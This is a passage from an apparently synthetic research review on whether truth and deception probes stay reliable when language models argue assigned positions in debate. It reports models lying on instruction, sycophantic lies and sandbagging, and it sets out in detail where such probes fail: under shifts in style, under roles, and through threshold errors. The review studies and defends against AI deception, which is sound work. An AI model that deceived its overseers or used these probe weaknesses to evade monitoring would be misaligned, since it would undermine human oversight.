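| For Sydney | Sydney is the capital | No | Yes |

The truth and assigned-side labels agree in the first two rows and are opposites in the last two. A probe fitted on speeches for correct answers is like the ally-fitted probe. If its AUROC for truth is 0.05 on speeches for wrong answers, its AUROC for the assigned side is 0.95 on the same speeches. The 0.05 therefore doesn't show that the model has lost track of the capital of Australia. An AUROC of 0.95 for truth would be encouraging, but it would show only that the probe tracked truth in these speeches, not that its fitting data ruled out tracking the assigned side instead.

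There is some reason to expect reversals in debate, since competent debaters nearly always defend the answer they are given, and Jayabahu's probes reversed most consistently in models that almost always followed their roles. However, his probes read the token immediately before a one-letter answer. That token has no obvious counterpart in a speech of a hundred words or more, especially when the model reads a candidate answer after the speech.

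Fitting a probe on both kinds of context requires labelled examples of false answers, which are hard to get when monitoring a model that has not yet been caught deceiving. They are easy to get in a debate, because the experimenter assigns the sides and can use any question with a known answer to produce a speech for each side. The order of the two answers in the prompt, and any letters attached to them, should vary at random for the same reason that the game changes its code on every trial.

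Even then, a probe could be tracking what the model would ordinarily say instead of what is true. The two always match if the experimenter keeps only questions that the model answers correctly by default, as Campbell and colleagues in effect did. Separating them requires questions that the model consistently answers incorrectly by default.

Labels can also be partly aliased, which is the usual case when the label is deception instead of truth. Some researchers train a probe on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions and treat it as a detector of lying. For rival trials run once under each instruction, Jayabahu gives the rate at which "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with "the answer was false" as

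γ = ½ [(1 − dₕ) + d_d]

where dₕ is the share of false answers under the honest instruction and d_d the share under the deceptive one. For one Llama model these were 0.118 and 0.688, which gives γ = 0.785. At γ = 1 nothing in the data can separate the two labels. For a debater that never defends the wrong answer when assigned the right one, and concedes in 5% of its wrong-side speeches, γ would be 0.975. Collecting even 25 concessions would then take about 500 wrong-side speeches.

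In the game, Gemma did not always obey the deceptive instruction. Jayabahu fitted probes to tell the two instructions apart, then checked whether their scores also separated the rival trials on which Gemma obeyed the deceptive instruction from those on which it did not. He held out one wording of the instruction at a time, and only two of the five tests had at least 25 trials of each kind. At the final layer, the AUROCs for those two tests were 0.607 and 0.080. The probes could recognise a deceptive instruction, but their scores did not consistently show whether Gemma had followed it.

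### Stated bits and inferred bits

All the perfect scores in the main comparison come from prompts that state the secret bit. A probe could be reading a copy of that statement carried forward through the network, which would be weak evidence of what the model believes. The prompt for a debater arguing that Sydney is Australia's capital doesn't state that the capital is Canberra. Debaters have to get the correct answer from their weights or, in the story debates, from thousands of tokens of text.

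Jayabahu addressed this with a version in which the model must infer the bit. One prompt gives queue P 74 items and queue Q 21, and defines an overflow bit as 1 if P holds fewer items than Q. The bit is therefore 0, but the prompt never states this. Some trials reverse the comparison, so the position of the larger number does not reveal the answer. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, a probe fitted on both roles stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, while a stated bit was readable by layer 4. At layers 8 and 16, before a linear probe could read the inferred bit, probes could already identify perfectly which number was larger and which rule applied. This order is hard to explain as simple copying. A probe fitted on two of the four scenarios also recovered the bit in the other two with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28 onwards.

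The inferred-bit results are also weaker than the main results in other ways. In one inferred-bit run, Gemma lied to rivals on only about 55% of trials and answered allies correctly on 73%. Three attempts at reward training all failed to produce a model that told allies the truth about an inferred bit and lied to rivals about it, so there is no inferred-bit counterpart of the model with the 0.006 score. In two evaluations of an instructed Llama, the probe fitted on both roles reached only 0.87 and 0.96 at the final layer, and the model answered allies correctly only about half the time.

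Even the inferred bit follows from two numbers and a rule in the prompt, and the reply is one token long. The method has not been tested on long speeches, so the game's perfect AUROCs don't show how well a probe would do on one. The game's contribution to the study of debate is its analysis of labels, which applies to text of any length.

### Decodable and used

Jayabahu also tested whether the probe directions influence the answer. Like Marks and Tegmark, he added a multiple of each direction to the residual stream, here just before the answer. In the reward-trained Gemma that always lied to rivals, the direction fitted on both roles made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the added vector was 1.35 times as long as a typical residual stream vector. In a reward-trained Qwen2.5-14B, it raised the share of truthful answers to 57% on rival trials where the true bit was 1, but only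 when the added vector was 2.18 times the typical length.

The ally-fitted direction was less accurate at detecting truth than the direction fitted on both roles, but pushing along it changed the model's answers more. At layer 32 of the instructed Gemma, it moved the share of truthful answers on those same trials between 16% and 93%, compared with 37% to 52% for the direction fitted on both roles. This would make sense if the ally-fitted direction lay closer to the answer the model was preparing to give. Jayabahu leaves the interpretation open because his method adds the same push to every trial, which may simply favour the answer "1". That answer is truthful when the bit is 1 and false when it is 0. At every strength tested at layer 32, the direction fitted on both roles left all answers false on trials where the bit was 0. At layer 24, strong enough pushes along either direction determined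 the answer on every trial, regardless of the bit.

Deleting a direction from the activations was also inconclusive. The model's behaviour did not change, but a newly fitted probe could still recover the bit perfectly, so the deletion had not removed the information. In the middle layers of the reward-trained Llama, copying the entire residual stream at this position from an ally trial into a rival trial flipped at least 99% of answers. However, this copies the bit, the user's role and the prescribed answer together, so it cannot show which of them the model relied on.

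## What truth probes read when a model takes one side of an argument

As a model argues that Sydney is the capital of Australia, its context fills with reasons for Sydney, many of which it wrote itself, whereas a model that lies by answering with a single letter has little in its context besides the instruction to lie. A truth probe applied during the argument could be responding to whether the claim is true, to the side the model is defending, or to the arguments accumulated in the transcript.

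The experiment closest to this situation comes from Google DeepMind. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked truth probe scores through whole conversations, including one in which two speakers take opposite sides. Scores for statements about a conversation's topic could reverse after a few exchanges, while scores for unrelated facts changed little.

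### Scoring both answers to a question

Most of the experiments used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The researchers prompted a language model to write yes/no questions and then to rewrite each one so that the opposite answer became true. "Yes" and "No" are therefore correct about equally often, and a probe cannot succeed by favoring one of them. The researchers removed ambiguous questions by hand. Generic questions concern basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") or the model's identity ("Are you a large language model?"). Other questions are specific to one conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience).

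For each question, the researchers supplied "Yes" as the model's answer in one run and "No" in another, and recorded the residual stream at that word. Unlike Jayabahu's probes, which read the token before the reply, a probe at this position can score an answer the model would never choose itself.

The probe is a logistic regression fitted on 90% of the generic questions, with the rest held out. To summarise its scores for a set of questions, Lampinen and colleagues use a margin:

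M = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's raw score for a question and an answer, aᵢ⁺ is the factual answer to question i, and aᵢ⁻ is the other answer. The margin is positive when the factual answers have the higher total score and negative when the non-factual answers do. The subtraction cancels any shift that affects both answers equally. Because the margin is a sum, one large difference can outweigh several small ones. For example, differences of +1, +1 and −4 give a margin of −2, although the probe ranks the answers correctly for two of the three questions.

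### Opposite day

The first probe was trained only on questions with no conversation before them, and it cleanly separated true from false answers to held-out questions. The researchers then placed a short script before the questions. In the script, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model plays along by denying that it is opposite day, then gives two sample answers, one of which puts all the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. The gap between the probe's scores for true and false answers shrank after the announcement, and by the end of the sample answers, false answers scored higher than true ones. A probe for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way. Both reversals also appeared in Qwen3 14B, with more noise.

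Gemma's own answers also changed, with its accuracy on general facts falling from 99.0% to 11.8%. Lampinen and colleagues therefore suspected that the probe had learned which answer was appropriate to give, which in ordinary question answering is also the factual one. The same aliasing made probes fitted on allies reverse on rivals. The team dealt with it in a similar way, by adding opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training set and labelling them by the facts. The main results below come from probes trained on both ordinary and opposite-day questions.

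The added examples separate the factual answer from the answer the situation calls for, but they don't separate the factual answer from what the speaker believes. Someone who says on opposite day that the Earth is larger than the sun knows that it is smaller. In every training example, with or without opposite day, the speaker would privately accept the factual answer, so a probe fitted on these examples could track either the truth or the speaker's belief. The two differ only when a character sincerely maintains something false, as the characters in the next conversations arguably do.

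### Consciousness and chakras

One conversation, which Shanahan and Singler published in 2024, is about whether the AI in it is conscious. In the other, an AI describes the spiritual power of chakras, which some Indian religious traditions regard as energy centres in the body, and ends by calling itself a god. The researchers included this more extreme case because its questions have less ambiguous answers. Gemma produced neither conversation. The researchers inserted each transcript into Gemma's context as though Gemma had produced it, then tested the questions at successive points.

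The table gives the share of questions that Gemma itself answered correctly in each context. These are not probe accuracies.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

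The probe scores followed a similar pattern. The margin for generic questions stayed roughly stable through both conversations, but the margin for questions about the topic became negative in each. The reversal appeared at about layers 24 to 26, the earliest layers where a probe could read factuality reliably, and persisted through later layers. To check whether the results depended on Gemma not having written the transcript, the researchers held the consciousness conversation again with Gemma, keeping the user's messages as close to the original as possible. The scores changed in much the same way.

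In these conversations, the probe's scores changed along with the model's answers. After the chakras conversation, Gemma answered every chakra question incorrectly, and the probe also scored the incorrect answers as more factual. This differs from the pattern Liu and colleagues labelled deception, in which the probe's scores and the model's answers disagree.

The generic questions stayed stable partly because the researchers chose the layer where the probe did best on held-out generic questions, including when tested in the target conversations. However, the order of the conditions was the same at every layer they analysed, so the choice of layer does not explain why topic questions reversed and generic ones did not.

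A more serious gap is that the researchers never fitted a new probe on topic questions inside the conversations. Their probe's training data contained no examples of a character who sincerely holds false views, so the truth may still be readable along another direction even though this probe's scores reversed. They did try Contrast-Consistent Search, which uses no truth labels and looks for a direction that gives "Yes" and "No" consistent, opposing scores. It usually did worse than chance on topic questions after a conversation, and it often failed even on generic ones.

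Among the smaller Gemma 3 models, the 12-billion-parameter version showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little. The smallest model may be worse at processing a long context, so the difference is not clean evidence about the effect of scale. Qwen3 14B could not be used to check the result in another model family because it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly without any conversation, so it had no reliable default for a conversation to reverse.

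### Stories and steering

Explicit fiction had a much weaker effect. In two further transcripts, the user asks for a science-fiction story and the model's turn contains one. After a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the scores for questions about it hardly changed. After a story about a language model that has Gemma's name and becomes conscious, they changed somewhat more, but still far less than in the conversations. The second story is the fairer comparison because it shares a topic with the consciousness conversation. Its result suggests that a context full of false or doubtful claims is not enough to reverse the scores. Prompts to speak as a historical figure also change truth scores only a little, so not every role reverses them either.

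Lampinen and colleagues also tested how answers changed when they pushed activations along a probe direction. They needed a different direction for this, fitted at the token before the answer to predict whether the answer should be "Yes". With no conversation in the context, pushing along it made Gemma answer "Yes" more often. After the chakras conversation, the same push made "Yes" less likely on chakra questions. For the consciousness questions, its effect was similar in both contexts. Because they fitted this direction at another token, the result doesn't show whether the factuality direction affects the output. But it shows that an intervention tested on plain questions can have the opposite effect in the middle of a conversation, so a test for decoupling during a debate must be run both inside and outside that debate.

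### Two speakers in one script

In the experiment most like a debate, the researchers used a script, written by a large language model, in which one copy of a language model argues that they are both conscious and another argues that they aren't. They replayed the script to Gemma and measured the factuality margin as the speakers alternated. After a few turns, the margin began to swing with the speaker whose role Gemma was playing. Both speakers share the same transcript apart from the latest message, so a steady accumulation of text can't easily explain the swings. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the swings reflect the role Gemma is playing rather than a more fundamental change in what the model knows or believes.

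This result is suggestive for debates about facts, but its topic limits how far it carries over. There is no agreed answer to whether a language model is conscious. The labels treat denial as the factual side, and Gemma's default answers mostly match them, so the margin is better read as measuring how close the scores are to Gemma's usual position than as measuring truth. Questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" are also about whoever is being asked, so if one character claims to be conscious and the other denies it, the right answer within the script changes with the speaker. A debate about the capital of Australia might produce smaller swings or none, because the answer does not depend on who is speaking.

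The script also differed from a real debate because Gemma did not have to find arguments, respond to an opponent or persuade a judge, and no reward depended on the outcome. The live conversation about consciousness gave similar results, which makes it less likely that replaying a script caused the swings, but that conversation had no opponent either. A closer test would have Gemma write both sides of debates on questions it answers correctly by default, and would use the probe to score both candidate answers after every speech.

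### How asserted premises move the scores

A debate transcript also differs from the consciousness script because debaters state premises about the world and draw conclusions from them. A probe's score for a conclusion can depend on the premises before it.

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured this dependence in Llama 2 and OLMo models. One of their datasets uses school science questions. An item might contain a question about when New York has its shortest period of daylight, the premise "New York is located in the northern hemisphere", labeled correct, and finally the answer "June", also labeled correct. Other versions negate the premises, replace them with unrelated ones, scramble their letters or leave them out.

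The researchers fitted a logistic probe on items without premises, then applied it to items with them. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the probe gave correct answers an average probability of truth of 0.78 and incorrect ones 0.24 when the text affirmed the relevant premises. When the text denied the same premises, the averages were 0.59 and 0.41. Denying the premises shrank the gap from 0.54 to 0.18 but did not reverse it. A debater who disputes true premises could have a similar effect on the scores, even if the model isn't assigned a role.

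Irrelevant text also affected this probe, with scrambled premises changing the score for the final statement about as much, on average, as the original premises did. When Schouten and colleagues trained the probe on items that already contained affirmed premises, relevant premises had a larger effect, and scrambled ones had only about half that effect. A truth score may therefore change during a debate merely because several hundred words of text are present. The comparison with a speech for the correct side helps control for this and for the effect of a question in the prompt.

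Rebuttals may also have little effect on a probe's scores. A second dataset describes a picture the model cannot see, for instance as showing four children playing in water, and then asks about a conclusion, such as that the children are wet. For conclusions that the description supported, a difference-of-means probe trained without descriptions gave an average score of 0.60 when the text called the description correct and 0.61 when it called the description incorrect. The level of these averages means little because the wording of a conclusion often gives away its label, a known flaw in the dataset. But calling the description incorrect barely changed the average. If the same happens in a debate, an opponent who repeats a false claim to reject it may do little to undo the claim's effect on the probe.

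A model can treat a premise as true because the text asserts it, or it can ignore the assertion and rely on its own assessment. Instruction tuning shifted the later layers of OLMo-7B towards accepting the assertion. Debaters are normally instruction-tuned models, so their truth scores may be especially sensitive to what a transcript claims.

These effects are partly causal. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, Schouten and colleagues shifted the activations of affirmed premises towards the "false" end of the probe direction without changing the text. Conclusions that followed from the premises became less probable, by up to about ten percentage points, and conclusions that contradicted them became more probable. A premise's position along the direction therefore influences the positions of later statements. The effect is modest, which suggests that information about the premise also reaches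 the conclusion by other routes.

### Context that contradicts what a model knows

Premises that conflict with a model's knowledge deserve separate attention, because a debater on the wrong side has to supply them. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, examined such cases in four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They prompted each model to support a statement or to refute it, with and without a passage of context, and recorded the residual stream just before its first token. For each statement they subtracted the activation for the false response from the activation for the true one. They call the difference a truth vector, v, and measure how far context turns it:

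θ = arccos[(v꜀ · vₙ) / (|v꜀| |vₙ|)]

The vector with context (v꜀) and the vector without it (vₙ) were nearly perpendicular in the early layers. The angle between them shrank in the middle layers and was smallest near layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B. It mostly levelled off in the later layers, but rose again in three of the four models when the context contradicted the model's stored knowledge.

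In every model, context that contradicted what the model had learned had a larger effect than context that agreed with it. At the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, contradictory context turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than various kinds of random or mismatched text did. Agreeing context turned it between 10 degrees less and about 2 degrees more than those same kinds of text. Adarsh and colleagues caution that the dataset was designed for larger models, so the smaller models they tested may not have learned some of the facts.

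Despite the name, the angle doesn't depend on which statements are true. For a true statement, v is the activation for supporting it minus the activation for refuting it. For a false statement, the order of subtraction is reversed. This flips the sign of both v꜀ and vₙ, so the angle between them would be the same even if every statement were mislabelled. The angle measures how context changes the direction of the difference between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it. This is useful for studying debate because that difference corresponds closely to the assigned side. A probe for the assigned side that was fitted on short prompts might therefore need refitting once a transcript contains evidence against the model's default answer. The experiment doesn't show whether a direction for truth turns by the same amount.

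### Arguing for and against a default answer

A model's performance in debates gives indirect evidence about whether its default answer still affects it while it argues the other side. If the assigned side completely replaced the default answer, the model should argue equally well for either side. But the models Carro and colleagues tested won more often when they defended their prior stance on a moral or opinion question.

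To measure this advantage, the researchers computed separate Elo ratings for each model when it defended its prior stance and when it argued against it. The difference between two Elo ratings predicts how often one competitor beats the other. All four models rated higher when defending their prior stance. In sequential debates, where the second speaker sees the first speaker's latest argument, Claude Sonnet 4 nearly matched OpenAI's o3 when each defended its prior stance. Claude's overall rating was far lower than o3's (6.0 against 107.6) because Claude did much worse when it argued against its prior stance.

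The higher quality ratings for arguments against the prior stance support the opposite conclusion. GPT-5-chat compared three pairs of arguments for each question and model, and it chose the arguments against the prior stance more often on relevance, clarity and use of evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). It chose them as less attacking in 46.38% of comparisons (p = 0.0027), so models attacked their opponents slightly more when they argued against their own stance.

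A bias in the judge could explain both results. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates. In simultaneous debates, it judged each question 24 times and chose the same answer 84.5% of the time on average, regardless of which model argued for it. Carro and colleagues infer that Haiku's prior views played a substantial part. If those views tend to match the debaters' views, a model will win more often on its default side without arguing any better. The win rates are therefore weak evidence that a model's default answer still influences the arguments it writes. The quality ratings show that models can write at least as well, by another model's standards, for a position they would not choose, but neither result shows what a probe would read.

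### Stated views after a debate

A model's answers after a debate are easier to interpret, because the experimenter can ask the same question beforehand. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, using moral dilemmas and requests that some models refuse on safety grounds. Two models discussed only cases on which they initially disagreed. The prompt told each model that the other would start with an opposing view and that it could argue for its own view. The models were therefore apparently defending their default positions rather than assigned ones.

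After the discussion, with the transcript still in context, the researchers asked the model the question again. They also gave it a related decision to make, and another model judged which position the decision implied.

| Model | Changed its stated view | Changed the position implied by its decision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% |
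| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% |

GPT-5's agreement moved an average of 29.2 points away from its initial side on a scale from 0 to 100. In a related experiment, one model tried to persuade the other with facts and research, and GPT-5 changed its stated view in 72.7% of cases. During this one-sided persuasion, stated views changed within the first few rounds, while decisions kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

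Some of these changes may have occurred because GPT-5's initial views were unstable, since the researchers asked for dilemmas without an obviously correct answer. GPT-5 changed its stated view on only 1.7% of political questions after doing web research on loosely related books, which suggests that it rarely changes answers at random, though the political questions may have been easier to answer consistently. Geng and colleagues did not examine activations or test how long the changes lasted. Because a dilemma or a safety request has no factual answer, their results do not show that GPT-5 would stop saying Canberra is Australia's capital after ten rounds of debate with someone arguing for Sydney.

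### A temporary role or a changed belief

Lampinen and colleagues interpret their reversals as the effect of a role. Alternatively, the conversation may change what the model believes, which here means its default answer. Neither change can outlast the context, because the weights stay fixed in all these experiments, but the two interpretations predict different results within a conversation. If the model is playing a role, the scores should change with the speaker and recover when the role ends. If the model has come to hold a new view, the scores should stay where they are after the speaker changes.

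The two-sided script is evidence for the role explanation, and so is the pattern of Gemma's errors after the chakras conversation, in which the character claims to be a god. Accuracy fell from 90.0% to 63.3% on questions about what Gemma is, but only from 99.0% to 95.0% on general facts.

The researchers also added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. The user says that the model has been undergoing evaluation and asks it to review its responses, and the model's scripted reply criticises its earlier claims. The margin for chakra questions moved substantially back towards the factual answers but did not become positive. If the role alone had caused the reversal, dropping it should have restored the scores. However, the earlier claims remained in the context, and the results on premises suggest that they would continue to affect the scores. The margin for generic questions also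 shrank after this exchange, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly, so a model's margins can change without a corresponding change in its answers.

Geng and colleagues' results are harder to explain as role-play. Their models argued for their own views and then often adopted the opponent's. A model that was only continuing its role would have kept its original answer. The text the models read, rather than the role they played, apparently changed their answers. The same may happen to a debater with an assigned side, which reads both the opponent's speeches and its own.

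On the present evidence, the model's role best explains the rapid swings, and the accumulated text probably explains some of what remains when the role changes. Both explanations assume that the probe measures truth, which its training data do not guarantee. If it tracks the current speaker's view instead, its readings would swing in the two-sided script even if the model represented its usual answer unchanged along another direction. An experimenter could check this by fitting a new probe on speeches for both sides of factual debates, then testing it on debates about new questions. If the new probe stayed accurate while the original swung, the facts would have been readable throughout, and the swings would show only which side the model was arguing.

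## What deception probes detect, and whether advocacy triggers them

Whether a debater lies when it argues for Sydney against its default answer depends on the definition of a lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition from Liars' Bench, a lie-detection benchmark (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025). Under this definition, a model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false, and its belief is whatever it consistently asserts under no pressure to lie. The debater therefore lies whenever it asserts that Sydney is the capital. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on a narrower category, strategic deception, which it defines as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to accomplish some outcome. It is much less clear that the debater's speech meets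 this definition, because the judge knows that the sides are assigned.

A deception probe is a classifier trained to tell honest responses from deceptive ones. Whether it flags a model arguing an assigned false position will depend more on how the honest and deceptive responses in its training data differed than on how deception is defined.

### One statement under two instructions

The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) builds on it and describes how it works. The researchers use a simple fact, such as one about the size of the blue whale, as the model's reply to two prompts. One prompt is "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world," and the other replaces "an honest person" with "a deceptive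 person." A logistic regression on the residual stream learns to distinguish which prompt preceded the reply. The researchers leave out the last five tokens of each reply, so the training data excludes the word that makes the sentence true or false.

| | Truth probe | Deception probe |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Whether the statement is true | Which instruction preceded the response |
| What varies in the training data | The statement | The instruction |
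| Tokens scored | Usually one, at the end of the statement | All tokens of the response, averaged |

A small model shows why the two probes can disagree. Suppose each activation is

a = μ + τg + δd

where τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and δ is +1 after the deceptive prompt and −1 after the honest one. Every statement appears once with each prompt, so the average value of τ is the same in both groups. Subtracting the honest average from the deceptive one leaves 2d, and the truth direction g cancels. A difference-of-means probe trained this way responds to truth only if d happens to overlap with g. On the other hand, d contains everything that the instruction changes, which may include an intention to deceive but also a character, a tone of voice, or an expectation about what comes next.

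The averaging matters too. For a response with tokens R, the score is

S(R) = (1/|R|) Σ w · hₜ

summed over the tokens t in R. Imagine a 200-token speech for Sydney in which 20 tokens state the false claim and the rest describe the harbour and the size of the city, all accurately. If the probe gives 3 to each token of the false claim and 0.2 to the others, the speech averages 0.48, and most of the signal has gone. If the probe responds to the instruction instead, the scores should be raised throughout, harbour included. Plotting scores token by token would therefore help to tell the two apart.

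Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set a score threshold meant to flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests, and reported that the probe then detected at least 96% of deceptive responses. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the ordinary answers, although the probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens. When Cooney and colleagues averaged each answer's token scores before setting the threshold, the detection rate on the role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

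The correction changes only the threshold, not the ranking of responses, so the AUROC is unaffected. But it shows that a claim like "1% false positives" can be fragile. The threshold is also set using ordinary assistant answers, so it may flag more or less than 1% of persuasive speeches. For a debate, speeches for the correct side would be the natural calibration set.

### The instruction or the lie

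Models do not always lie when told to, so researchers can check whether a probe responds to the lie or to the instruction. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on four Gemma 3 models, using factual questions with prompts that asked for honest or deliberately false answers. Between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" examples contained a correct answer, and the probes scored these just as highly as the real lies. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 1.000 on examples where the model lied and 0.998 on those where it answered correctly despite being told to lie. Kumar notes that the probes may be detecting an "intent to deceive" that the model failed to carry out, or they may be recognising a type of prompt. The second explanation needs fewer assumptions, and it agrees with Jayabahu's finding that probes which recognised a deceptive instruction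 did not reliably show whether the model had followed it.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the pair of prompts, the facts, the layer and the tokens, to test which of these affected how well the probes detected deception on other datasets. The prompt pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance and the choice of facts for 2.5%. A repeat on Llama 3.3 70B gave similar figures. The researchers reach a more favorable conclusion, that the probes detect deceptive intent rather than content. But the honest and deceptive halves of the training data contain identical facts, so the choice of facts should matter little whatever the probes had learned. The results rule out a detector of particular facts, but they don't establish whether the probes detect intent or the wording of an instruction.

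Their results by dataset are more informative. The baseline column uses Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' prompts, and the last column gives the best result from 16 pairs of more specific prompts, on topics such as concealment, bluffing and overt lies.

| Dataset | Baseline AUROC | Best specific prompt pair |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
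| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The last column is an upper bound because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best performer for each dataset after seeing the results. Choosing a single prompt pair in advance raised the average over ten datasets only from 0.689 to 0.721.

The convincing game, from Liars' Bench, is the nearest of these to advocacy. The model tries to persuade a user of a claim, and the probe separates deceptive attempts from honest ones almost perfectly. This result may not extend to a debater on the wrong side, because Natarajan and colleagues attribute the high score to the explicit prompt to lie, which is the cue these probes learn from. Khan and colleagues' debaters had nearly identical prompts, so a probe that mainly detects an instruction to deceive would have little basis for telling their speeches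 apart.

The known-facts part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, is a better match in this respect because the pressure often comes from a role. The baseline probe does worse than chance on it. In one example, the prompt makes the model a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the baseline probe flags the answer as deceptive. A probe trained on instructions to state the opposite of the facts correctly classifies it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the baseline probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. If so, a debater who stops arguing that Sydney is Australia's capital and admits that it is Canberra could score as more deceptive than one who argues for Sydney to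 the end.

Probes may also rely on style. When Kumar had models answer in eight styles, including pirate talk, slang and formal academic prose, the probes for the largest model fell to chance. Adding four of the styles to the training data brought the average AUROC on the other four back up to 0.983. So a deception probe trained on short factual sentences could fail on debate speeches just because they are rhetorical, and training on speeches might fix this.

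### From one kind of lie to another

Probes also fail on lies that are not role-based. Liars' Bench contains seven datasets, with 72,863 responses that four open models generated themselves. According to Al Zami and colleagues, probes trained on pairs of instructions are close to chance on most of these datasets at the usual 1% threshold. They do worst on a dataset where the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has been shown to know it. On that dataset, the benchmark's layer-20 probe for Llama-3.3-70B has an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually ranks honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained the same way at layer 40 has an AUROC of 0.936, but it still flags none of the 139 lies at the 1% threshold. On a different dataset, about insider trading, the layer-40 probe ranks honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

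Some of the benchmark's labels are also doubtful. Cooney and colleagues had another model check a related set, in which models choose wrong answers to hazardous questions. It disagreed with the marked correct answer for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest responses. The checking model can be wrong too, but this many errors could change a detector's score considerably.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that such failures don't mean models lack a general representation of truthfulness. They wrote true and false statements of five types (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and trained a probe on each. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probes transferred well between all five types and to some existing tests of strategic lying. On two other datasets, they performed close to chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

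One of these datasets contains sycophantic lies. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions with no extra context, then asked again with a biography of an expert user who had already stated an answer. A response counts as a lie if the model abandons its original answer for the user's. In the other dataset, which they call expectation-inverted, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The researchers reversed the labels here, so a true statement counts as the lie because it breaks the expectation the prompt sets up.

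Reversing the labels does not explain these probes' poor results, because swapping them only turns an AUROC of 0.55 into 0.45. Under the dishonest prompt, the probes barely separated true statements from false ones with either labelling. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, it did well on every one, which they take as evidence of a general direction that the narrower probes had missed. But to do well on the expectation-inverted set, a probe must score false statements as honest. Such a probe may be tracking whether a reply suits its situation, and it could then score a speech for the wrong side of a debate as honest.

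Their account of why some probes transfer also bears on how to measure rotation. The ordinary cosine between two probe directions explained 56% of the variation in how well one probe worked on another's data. A version weighted by Σ, the covariance of the test activations, explained 98%:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

Two probes with weights w_A = (1, 1) and w_B = (1, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0, which suggests they are unrelated. But if the activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the weighted cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98. The probes will rank almost everything the same way because the activations vary little along the axis on which they disagree. An angle like the 55 degrees that Sturgeon and colleagues found after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a frozen probe has stopped working.

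Ying and colleagues also compared base models, which are trained only to predict text, with the chat models developed from them by further training. Probes trained on the factual types (all but the ethical statements) detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in both the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama base models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the corresponding chat models. The probe directions were also further apart in the chat models. A probe trained on sycophantic lies still detected them easily in the 70-billion-parameter chat model, which suggests that further training changed the direction representing these lies more than it weakened the representation.

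This is evidence that training can change how a model's representation of truth for one kind of response relates to its representation for others. It doesn't identify which part of training caused the change, because chat training combines many kinds of data and reward, and the comparison covers only the models before and after it. Transfer was also weak before chat training. Still, a sycophantic model and an assigned debater both defend an answer that someone else has chosen, so the result gives some reason to suspect that training for advocacy could have a similar effect.

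### Asking the model whether it lied

Instead of scoring a whole speech, researchers can ask the model about it afterwards. Cooney and colleagues built a "Did you lie?" probe on this idea. For training, they prompt the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then insist that it was honest. The model says which country a famous city is in, and the researchers then ask whether it lied in its last message. The probe reads the residual stream at the token where the model answers yes or no. Because the model is sometimes told to confess its lies and sometimes to deny them, the answer alone does not reliably show whether it lied.

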